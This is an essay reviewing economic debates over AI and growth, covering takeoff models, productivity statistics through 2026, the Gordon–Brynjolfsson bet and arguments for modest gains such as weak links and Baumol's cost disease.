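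| Bloom and colleagues 2020 | *American Economic Review* | Journal referees |
| Hanson 1998 | Paper announced on a mailing list | No journal review |
| Yudkowsky 2013 | Technical report of his own institute | No journal review |
| Nordhaus 2015 | NBER working paper, then a journal in 2021 | Journal referees for the 2021 version |
| Aghion and colleagues 2019 | NBER conference volume | Conference discussants |
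| Davidson 2021 | Website of his employer, Open Philanthropy | Economists he invited |

Other economists already knew Gordon and Summers and came to hear them, which counted for more than approval from referees. Gordon had spent a year presenting his argument before he released the paper. Takeoff writers mostly reached other takeoff writers. *Takeaways from some reading about economic effects of human-level AI* recommends blog posts by Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, a podcast with the economist Philip Trammell, a forum post by Ben Garfinkel, and Davidson's report.

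Stagnation and takeoff research also had different funders. The Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, supported Gordon's 2012 research. Open Philanthropy paid for Roodman's and Davidson's reports and helped fund Erdil and Besiroglu. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to spend on reducing risks from AI. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that the chance of developing AI that makes world output grow 20 to 30 percent a year was about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such high probabilities.

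A funder that already takes AI risk seriously may be inclined to accept an answer that justifies its concern. Davidson's report finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible, though, and Open Philanthropy published critical reviews of it. One was by Benjamin Jones, who had written about AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he called the report balanced and clear but thought growth of 30 percent "very unlikely".

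They also disagreed about how much growth could rise, judging from history. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise wasn't out of the question. Jones objected that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He thought history showed only that growth could rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3 percent, since growth had by then risen by only a few tenths of a point. The lack of precedent therefore doesn't rule out a rise to 30 percent, though Davidson acknowledged that his argument didn't make one likely.

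Jones also calculated that 25 years of such growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, while Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. He concluded that the world would have to repeat all of history's gains ten times over. The comparison is less extreme when counted in doublings. A hundredfold gain takes between six and seven doublings and a thousandfold gain takes ten, so the world would still need about one and a half times as many doublings in 25 years as it has had in all of history.

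This was a serious professional review and, unlike most journal reviews, it is public. But it didn't bring the argument to economists who weren't already looking for it.

### Slow growth was visible and a takeoff wasn't

The simplest explanation for the neglect of takeoff models is that economists saw a slowdown in their data and no sign of a takeoff. Fortune (2017) observed that growth in productivity and output had slowed, even though it seemed absurd to call innovation weaker after a decade of smartphones, gene editing and advances in AI. Nordhaus had found few signs of a takeoff in his tests, and Davidson conceded that growth wasn't speeding up.

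The slowdown also shaped how economists approached AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of technological prediction, notes that much of the work connecting AI to productivity came out of research on why productivity had slowed. An economist who starts from that research will ask whether AI can bring growth back to its old rate, while someone who starts from what the machines might be able to do will ask whether growth could go far beyond it.

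This explanation has good documentary support, but it is incomplete. Economists do study futures that haven't shown up in the data. Climate models, for example, use growth forecasts to 2100. The people who made those forecasts had every reason to consider a technology that might change growth within the century, yet their field neglected the possibility of a takeoff. Few economists made such forecasts, however, and Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth*, called the literature on them thin.

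### Models designed for steady growth

Economists had also built their models to reproduce the steady growth of the past century, as Charles Jones did when he revised Romer's model. Davidson examined papers that projected world output to 2100 and found that most of them treated technology as exogenous, meaning that the modeler chooses its growth rate and nothing in the model can change it. AI therefore can't speed up invention in these models, however capable it becomes.

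There is direct evidence that the forecasting models left out the feedback a takeoff depends on. Growth theory in general is harder to blame. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that almost all conventional growth models predict explosive growth if firms can build substitutes for workers at a reasonable cost. Any growth theorist could have adopted that one assumption, as Hanson did.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) gives two reasons why economists disliked explosive models: they lacked empirical support, and they required production without diminishing returns. The second objection was sensible while human labor was essential, but not if machines are the workers. Few economists needed to state the common assumption that machines would never fully replace people, but those who rejected explosive models because of diminishing returns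 were in effect relying on it.

### The dot-com boom and the financial crisis

Computers had raised hopes in the 1990s and then disappointed, which could have made economists wary of promises about the next digital technology. Gordon wrote that the outlook was already dismal in 2007 but that few had noticed amid the euphoria over the internet. The same boom and slump, however, led Brynjolfsson to expect another surge.

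Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Hanson announced his model in 1998, when enthusiasm for computers was close to its peak, but the model was marginal then too. Gordon was already playing down computers in 2000, before the boom ended. So disappointment can't have started the neglect of takeoff models, though it may have prolonged it.

The financial crisis, which came later still, clearly set the agenda for Summers, but Gordon deliberately wrote as if it had never happened, and Cowen dated the start of the slowdown to 1973. The crisis may have won all three a larger audience, since readers in 2012 had just lived through several bad years. It may also have drawn macroeconomists away from questions about the distant future. The evidence for both effects is circumstantial.

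### Journals and outsiders

Economists who work on transformative AI have complained in online discussions that referees dislike unfamiliar assumptions and that editors play it safe. These economists have direct experience, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Without knowing how many takeoff papers journals received and rejected, we can't tell whether editors were hostile or economists seldom submitted such papers.

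The published work fits the idea that journal editors wanted testable research. Bloom and colleagues had decades of data, and Nordhaus had checked his predictions against American statistics. But purely theoretical work could still be published in a respectable venue, as Aghion, Jones and Jones showed with their conference chapter. It presumably helped that they were established growth theorists.

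Takeoff writers might have had more influence on economics if they had been insiders. Yudkowsky has no university degree, and economists had little reason to look for growth theory in his institute's reports or on the mailing list where Hanson announced his model. By his own account, Gordon's ideas were also unorthodox, but he was a senior professor who used the profession's usual terms and data.

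Unfamiliar language can't fully explain why takeoff models were marginal, because Hanson's model used standard tools and he taught in an economics department for most of the period. Nordhaus, a famous Yale economist who would win the Nobel prize in 2018, published his working paper on the singularity in 2015. He wrote in ordinary terms, but few economists took up the subject, so the writers' backgrounds were probably a secondary obstacle.

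### Does economics training mislead people about AI?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, blames training in economics. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes 2025), he argues that economic ideas that work well for ordinary technology fail for artificial general intelligence. By this he means a system of chips, software and remotely operated robots that could do whatever an ambitious adult can, such as founding a company or learning a new trade.

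- **Labor and capital.** Economists divide inputs into people and equipment. An AI of this kind is manufactured like equipment but can find its own work as people do, so intuitions about machines mislead.
- **Equilibrium.** When more people join an economy, they also create new demand, so wages needn't fall. When firms make more of a product, they learn to make it more cheaply. AI workers would combine the two: demand for them would keep up with supply while their cost kept falling. Byrnes concludes that their numbers would grow explosively and never settle at an equilibrium.
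- **GDP.** A technology can transform life while adding little to measured output, so arguments about GDP can miss how much has changed.
- **Trade.** Textbooks show that trading beats isolation. They don't consider that a much more powerful party might do better by taking what it wants.

Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who had reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, agreed almost entirely. He wrote that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people use. He proposes replacing labor and capital with "hardware", which does physical work, and "software", which processes information and includes both human brains and computer programs.

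Other readers objected to the point about equilibrium. A market is in equilibrium when buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the current price, and that can be true every day while the quantity doubles every month. Economists have modeled growing economies this way for decades. The objection is right about the meaning of "equilibrium", but it doesn't refute the feedback loop. Byrnes accepted that the loop wouldn't run to infinity but still expected growth far beyond anything in history.

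The economics blog post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* defends equilibrium reasoning against a different scenario, in which AI layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs. It argues that falling prices would counter this spiral by leading people to buy more. This reply works against a spiral of collapsing demand but less well against Byrnes's argument, and the post itself accepts that economic growth can build on itself.

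Another reply was that economists didn't expect AI to become so capable soon, an opinion they shared with most other academics, including many computer scientists. Their skepticism would then be a judgment about technology, which economics courses neither teach nor correct. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists and AI experts in 2025–26 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents' disagreements came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

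Byrnes conceded that other fields have similar blind spots, and said he would now write "worse" instead of "dumber". His evidence comes from conversations and from posts and papers by prominent economists. It shows that some economists leave out the possibility of far more capable AI without saying so, but not that economics courses caused the omission. Showing that would require comparing students before and after they took economics, or economists with equally educated people in other fields.

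### The economists who did study a takeoff

Research on takeoff had more support among growth theorists than its reputation suggests. Anton Korinek, Growiec and Trammell reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in depth, and Charles Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl sent comments. Jones had worked on both slowing growth and takeoff, since his idea production function applies to both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports some support for very fast growth in the economics literature, alongside a wide range of other views.

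By then the topic was moving into the profession's main institutions. Restrepo (2025), of Yale, wrote a chapter for an NBER volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*. He begins by assuming that computers can do all economically valuable work, much as Hanson did in 1998. Economists had needed no new mathematics since then, but they had seen language models write essays and computer programs. This suggests many had avoided the topic mainly because they didn't believe machines could replace workers so completely.

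## Has AI appeared in the productivity statistics?

American output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous twelve years. AI may account for some of the recent growth, but growth picked up before most firms were using generative AI.

Economists had begun arguing about AI and weak productivity several years earlier. In a paper for a 2017 conference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked why productivity was growing so slowly while AI was improving so quickly. Error rates on ImageNet, a standard photo-labeling test, had fallen from over 30 percent in 2010 to less than 5 percent in 2016, yet output per hour had grown only 1.3 percent a year since 2005.

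### Four explanations and the case for delay

The paper considered four explanations. Three matched those Brynjolfsson had listed for computers in 1993: unmeasured gains, gains wasted in rivalry between firms, and a delay before gains appeared. The fourth was that people expected too much of AI, as they had of fusion power, which for sixty years had been described as twenty years away.

The economists favored delay as the explanation, as David had for computers, partly because it allowed both the hopes and the statistics to be right. To show that a slow decade needn't lead to another, they compared American productivity growth over ten-year periods since 1948 with growth in the preceding ten years. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than 0.1 extra points in the next, and past growth explained under 1 percent of the variation. But their 50 periods overlap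 heavily and cover only about seven separate decades. By the more cautious of their two error estimates, the true figure could be as high as 0.6, in which case a slow decade would help predict the next one. The test therefore weakens the case for Gordon's habit of extending recent trends, but it gives no reason to expect a recovery.

"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" estimates the possible gains from two uses of AI. In 2016, about 3.5 million people worked as drivers in American private industry. If autonomous vehicles cut that number to 1.5 million, private employers would need 120 million workers instead of 122 million to produce the same output. Productivity would be 1.7 percent higher, a gain of 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. If AI replaced 60 percent of the 2.2 million people in call centers, productivity would rise by about another 1 percent.

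Together the two changes would add about 0.27 points a year, less than a fifth of the 1.5-point slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. The optimists needed many more uses of this size, and expected to find them because they regarded AI as a general-purpose technology.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed the argument about delay into a theory of measurement called the productivity J-curve. In this theory, measured productivity dips and later rises while firms make investments that statisticians don't count. The three economists credited Lawrence Summers with suggesting the comparison to the letter J.

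Syverson explains the mechanism in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. If a firm pays employees to put up an office building, the building counts as output. If it pays them to reorganize the firm around AI, the accounts usually show their wages as a cost and nothing as output, even though the new organization is also a kind of capital that will help the firm produce more for years.

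An imaginary firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of output a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Each year of this work is worth 10 units, the output the ten would otherwise have made, and raises the firm's output by 2 units in every later year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Output sold | Uncounted investment | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
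|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 92 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the first year, although the workers are as productive as before. It then jumps 13 percent in the third year, when true productivity rises only 2 percent. Measured TFP is also wrong in the third year. The extra 4 units are the return on 20 units of investment, but an economist whose data leave out that investment will credit them to TFP.

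The error in the growth rate depends on changes in uncounted investment. If the firm kept ten workers on redesign every year, its measured productivity would always be too low but would grow at nearly the right rate. A national dip therefore requires firms to keep shifting more effort into reorganization. The three economists found that for earlier technologies, the dip could last well over a decade and the total error could exceed 10 percent.

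So slow measured growth doesn't prove that AI is having no effect. But to test the theory, economists have to measure the hidden investment separately, for example by counting the hours employees spend on reorganization. Syverson himself thinks it is too early to know where on the curve the economy is.

### What the official figures show

Output per hour in US nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, published on November 5 (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent while hours barely changed. These annual rates assume that the quarter's pace lasts a whole year. Productivity in the third quarter was up 2.1 percent from a year earlier.

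Quarterly productivity growth rates are too erratic to show a trend. They reached 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and fell to 0.8 percent two quarters later. Averages over longer periods are more informative, but they depend on the starting date.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 | Official |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | Official |
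| End of 2019 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | Official, August 2026 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | Official, November 2026 |
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | about 2.2 | Syverson |
| 2025 | 2.7 | Brynjolfsson |
| 2025 | 2.1 | Official |

Jason Furman also averages from late 2019 and gets 2.1 percent, the same figure as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). His starting point is just before the pandemic, so his average includes a large rise and fall that Syverson thinks was mostly an illusion. When restaurants and hotels closed, for instance, many workers with low output per hour dropped out of the average and later returned. Syverson avoids most of this by starting in mid-2022. The two averages are close, so the choice of starting point doesn't explain the improvement on the 2010s.

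Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7 percent for 2025 is harder to reconcile with the official figure. He made it early in 2026, before the official data for 2025 were complete. The method of averaging can account for part of the difference. In the business sector including farms, average productivity was 2.2 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, but it rose 2.5 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which is still below his estimate.

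Revisions can also change measured productivity growth. Statisticians first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent, cut it to 0.3 percent in June, as Quartz (2026) reported, and restored it to 0.8 percent in August. They later raised their estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Revisions to single quarters hardly affect an average over nearly seven years, but larger revisions do. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row without changing output. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

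Even accurate figures for output per hour can mislead about technology. When demand picks up, firms often get more out of the workers and machines they already have before they hire or buy more, so productivity rises without any new technology. John Fernald of the San Francisco Fed publishes a total factor productivity (TFP) series that tries to remove this effect. If TFP grows 1.2 percent in a year and firms use their workers and equipment 0.5 percent more intensively, the adjusted figure is 0.7 percent.

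Fernald can't observe effort directly, so he infers it from changes in working hours, and his figures for a single year are uncertain. But he is trying to measure what matters for judging whether AI has improved technology. Syverson notes that TFP shows the same recent pattern as output per hour, so extra equipment is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though more intensive use of workers and machines could still explain some of it.

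### Did AI cause the improvement?

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates its start to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was still some months away. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. Both can raise productivity by moving workers to better-run firms, and both fit the date better than AI does.

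Four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judged that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that most of the pickup came from factors that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists still expect AI to bring large and lasting productivity gains.

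Productivity growth has also slowed since AI use became common. Business-sector productivity rose 3.0 percent in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025, and 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If AI were the main force behind the national figures, growth would be expected to rise over this period. Three figures can't settle the matter, since AI might have offset some other drag on growth, or firms might have been putting more effort into reorganization that the statistics don't count. But the figures don't support the idea that AI is already speeding up growth year by year.

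Syverson also looked for AI's influence by comparing sectors. For each one, he calculated how much more it contributed to national productivity growth in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, and compared this with the share of its businesses that had adopted AI, weighted by employment. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants.

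Sectors that used more AI tended to show larger improvements, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with little AI and a large improvement. Without it, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson warns against dropping an observation because it doesn't fit. The later period also begins three years before ChatGPT, so a sector's improvement could have ended before it bought any generative AI. Firms in information and finance also gained from other digital tools, such as video meetings.

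Andrew McAfee was less cautious. He titled his post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, but admitted underneath that he should have written "probably here". There is good evidence that AI has raised productivity in particular workplaces, and McAfee may be right about the country as well. So far the national figures have improved, and AI could have helped to sustain that improvement after 2022, but there is no reliable way to tell how much.

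### The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson have a bet on productivity growth in the 2020s, registered with Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the future. Brynjolfsson predicts that productivity in American private nonfarm business will grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon bets that it won't. The stakes are modest, and the winnings go to charity.

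The measure covers about three quarters of the economy. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and farms, so gains from AI in public schools or nonprofit hospitals won't directly help Brynjolfsson.

The decade contains 40 quarters of growth, counting from the level at the end of 2019, and official data cover the first 27. At 1.8 percent a year, productivity would end the decade 19.5 percent above its starting level. At 2.2 percent a year, it has already risen about 15.8 percent. The growth rate *x* needed over the remaining 13 quarters solves

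1.022^6.75 × (1 + *x*)^3.25 = 1.018^10

The exponents are numbers of years, and *x* is about 1.0 percent a year. Brynjolfsson beats Gordon if growth averages more than that from here on. The break-even rate was 1.2 percent based on the August figure of 2.1 percent through mid-2026, so the latest quarter and the revisions improved Brynjolfsson's chances.

If productivity growth fell straight back to its 2007–19 rate of 1.5 percent, the decade would still average almost 2.0 percent and Brynjolfsson would win. Gordon needs growth closer to the 2006–16 rate, the worst in his table, when output per hour in the whole economy grew 0.97 percent a year. Growth could be that slow again. A deep recession might also help him, though it could raise productivity at first, as the pandemic did.

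The break-even rate is uncertain because the official average is rounded and may be revised. A true average between 2.15 and 2.25 percent would put the break-even rate between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. Revisions could change it more, since lowering the average for the first 27 quarters to 2.0 percent would raise the rate needed for the remaining quarters to 1.4 percent.

McAfee noted that Brynjolfsson had not yet claimed victory. In August 2026, fourteen forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus together gave him a 66 percent chance of winning, based on their answers to the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That seems low, because he could win even if growth returned to its previous slow pace, but the group is small and some forecasters may not have updated their answers.

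### Why the result won't settle the larger dispute

Brynjolfsson could win the bet without any help from AI, because the threshold of 1.8 percent is below the average productivity growth of 2.1 percent since 1947. Nearly 12 of the 40 quarters had also passed before ChatGPT appeared. To credit AI with the result, an economist would have to know how fast productivity would have grown without it. If that rate was 1.5 percent, AI could account for the whole margin, but if it was 2 percent, Brynjolfsson would have won anyway.

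A win for Gordon would not show that AI had failed either. A recession late in the decade could lower productivity by cutting output faster than firms cut hours, and the average growth rate depends heavily on the level of productivity in the last quarter. Firms might also put so much effort into reorganizing that measured output stayed low until after 2029. The bet also covers only one decade, whereas his thesis about the great inventions was about many.

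The two men are also betting about growth rates far below those of a takeoff. If output per hour grew 2.2 percent a year through 2028 and then jumped 30 percent in 2029, the average for the decade would be 4.7 percent. A final average near 2 percent would therefore be good evidence that nothing like explosive growth had reached American business by the end of 2029. It would be much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because in the takeoff models growth can look ordinary for years while machines take over more of the work. In the earlier example, where machines already do everything, an economy whose capital is growing 5 percent a year still takes 47 years to reach growth of 30 percent.

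The division of income, which Nordhaus also tracked, might give an earlier signal. Workers' share of nonfarm business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves at most 47 percent for capital, since the remainder also includes some taxes. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth took off when capital's share reached about 80 percent. Capital's actual share had also begun rising two decades before generative AI.

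## Why might very capable AI raise growth only modestly?

The official figures can't yet show how much AI will add to growth, so economists have tried to estimate it. Several accept that AI is already remarkable and still expect single-digit growth for a decade or more. They argue that AI will improve only part of the economy for a long time, and that the rest will hold back overall growth. This argument doesn't rely on Gordon's premise that the greatest inventions lie in the past.

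### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025; first circulated in 2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He applied Hulten's theorem to individual tasks. Under this theorem, when part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the percentage cost saving times that part's share of GDP. For example, if trucking accounts for 3 percent of GDP and its costs fall by a tenth, productivity rises by 0.3 percent.

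| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 19.9 percent |
| Part of those tasks where firms would profit from using AI within ten years | 23 percent |
| Share of the economy affected | 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27 percent |
| Saving in total costs, since labor is a little over half of them | 14.4 percent |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent |

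Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A single data release has changed the official average for productivity growth since 2019 by more than that, so nobody could detect an effect this small in the statistics. He thought even this estimate might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that AI learns easily. He lowered his estimate of the total gain over ten years to 0.53 percent to account for harder tasks.

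Two of the inputs look low today. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system to automate one task. A general model spreads that cost across many tasks. The 27 percent averages two studies of early AI assistants, one with professionals writing short documents and one in customer service. Those studies are weak evidence about agents that can finish a day's programming on their own.

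Because the method multiplies its inputs, raising any of them raises the result in proportion. If firms used AI for every task it could affect, the gain would be 2.9 percent instead of 0.66. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. That estimate doesn't require extreme assumptions. If AI could affect 40 percent of tasks, firms used it for four fifths of those, and costs fell by 22 percent, TFP would rise by 7 percent in ten years.

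Critics object more to what Acemoglu left out. His estimate covers tasks that AI takes over from people and tasks that it helps people do better. It doesn't count further improvements in work that machines already do, or entirely new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the estimate also omits the possibility that AI will change research. In the takeoff models, most of the acceleration comes from the feedback between AI and research or from building more machine workers, and Acemoglu's estimate includes neither.

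The formula couldn't produce a takeoff with any inputs. If AI did every task in the economy at no cost, the share and the saving would both be 100 percent, and the formula would give a gain of 100 percent, or 7.2 percent a year over ten years. In reality, output would have no obvious limit. The formula misses this because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. Acemoglu's result is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 might do for existing work, but it isn't evidence against explosive growth, because his method rules that out from the start.

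### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In "A.I. and Our Economic Future", Charles Jones writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he considers what would happen if machines could do every task a person can. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but slowly, because of weak links, the tasks that nobody can yet speed up. Jones takes this idea from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, which the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 helped inspire. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, and the shuttle was lost however good its other parts were.

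Suppose the economy consists of 100 equally important tasks and total output is their harmonic mean:

output = 100 / (1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂ + … + 1/*y*₁₀₀)

Each *y* is the amount of one task that gets done. If every *y* is 1, output is 1. If AI does two of the tasks in unlimited quantities, their terms in the sum fall to zero and output rises to 100/98, or about 1.02. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so by this calculation infinite free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

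The table extends the example to more tasks. In the "idle" columns, the workers and equipment that used to do the automated tasks do nothing. In the "moved" columns, they all switch to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. The growth rates assume the change takes 20 years and nothing else improves.

| Tasks automated | Output, idle | Growth a year, idle | Output, moved | Growth a year, moved |
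|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.1 percent | 1.04 | 0.2 percent |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 percent | 4 | 7.2 percent |
| 90 | 10 | 12 percent | 100 | 26 percent |
| 99 | 100 | 26 percent | 10,000 | 58 percent |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. In the idle case, automating the first 50 of 100 tasks doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 multiplies it by ten. Automating the last task removes the limit on output.

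The result also depends on how well one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the idle case:

output multiple = [1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution among tasks. The harmonic mean has a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes tasks harder to substitute for one another and the gains smaller. With a σ of 0.3, output would rise by only about 19 percent if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. Automating 99 percent of the economy would multiply output by 7, compared with 100 when σ is 0.5.

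These small numbers apply only if former office workers stay idle. If some became nurses or electricians, the gain would be larger. The "moved" columns overstate the gain, since programmers need time to become good electricians and AI can't create more land. The true figure should lie between the two. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect little from automating software alone, but a weaker reason to expect little from automating half the economy.

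William Baumol's "cost disease" describes how weak links slow growth over time. Coey (2025) explains it with an economy that produces only computer code and housing. Suppose people start by spending half their income on each, code output grows 20 percent a year, and housing doesn't grow. Total growth is then 10 percent. But code keeps getting cheaper and can't replace housing, so its share of spending shrinks. When that share has fallen to 5 percent, total growth is only 1 percent, even though code output still grows 20 percent a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already applied the same reasoning to AI in their conference chapter.

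Computers have followed this pattern. Their share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. This is good evidence that computing is a poor substitute for other things people want, but weaker evidence about AI, since most of those computers couldn't provide them.

Jones sees the same effect within jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI does every task, as it may in taxi driving.

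### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also built a full model, in which automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation profitable. They first estimated that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country's TFP growth between then and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have achieved little, because the other tasks would have limited output.

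In Jones and Tonetti's baseline forecast, machines keep improving as they have in business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than without any acceleration. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. But for the next 75 years, this path looks almost the same as one in which growth eventually explodes.

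In the fast forecast, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 raise the figure for 2040 to 13 percent. Growth has already fallen behind the forecast, which begins in 2020 at more than 4 percent a year, about twice the actual rate since then.

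These forecasts depend on uncertain estimates of past automation. Nobody had records of which tasks firms had automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". They conclude that, for business as a whole, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation has happened only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

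The baseline is also close to a tipping point. In the model, a 1 percent increase in output eventually funds enough new ideas and automation to raise income per person by 0.95 percent. If that figure exceeded 1 percent, growth would explode. By the paper's approximation, it would cross that threshold if firms automated 1.8 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent. Crossing it would barely change the next few decades because the process is so slow near the threshold, which makes the forecast for 2050 more robust than the one for 2150.

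Weak links slow the benefits of AI but could bring harm sooner. Jones points out that someone who damages one essential link, such as the payment system, can damage everything that depends on it.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) answer "probably not". The two economists describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year.

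They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the next ten for income to double within the 15 years.

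This exercise exposes careless forecasts but doesn't show which level is right. People judge what is plausible by what they have seen, which would have badly misled a forecaster in 1800.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labor. They argue that for this to happen soon, five assumptions must all hold:

1. Firms automate work quickly and across the whole economy.
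2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines can make.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The conclusion requires all five assumptions, so it looks unlikely even to someone who finds each one plausible. If the assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five hold. But success on one makes success on another more likely, because AI that can automate research can probably help design the robots needed for economy-wide automation.

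The last assumption may not be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that cheap enough machine workers could produce growth of 30 percent a year without any new knowledge. Their result depends on the first assumption, fast automation across the whole economy, which is the hardest of the five to do without.

The second assumption is Baumol's point again. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend more on things that still need a person or a scarce material. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects the economy to shift toward a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of what the customer is paying for. A patient may want a human therapist even if a program gives equally good advice. This shift could keep people employed while holding down measured growth. How much it slows growth depends on how large the relational sector becomes, and nobody has yet seen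 what people buy when nearly everything else is cheap.

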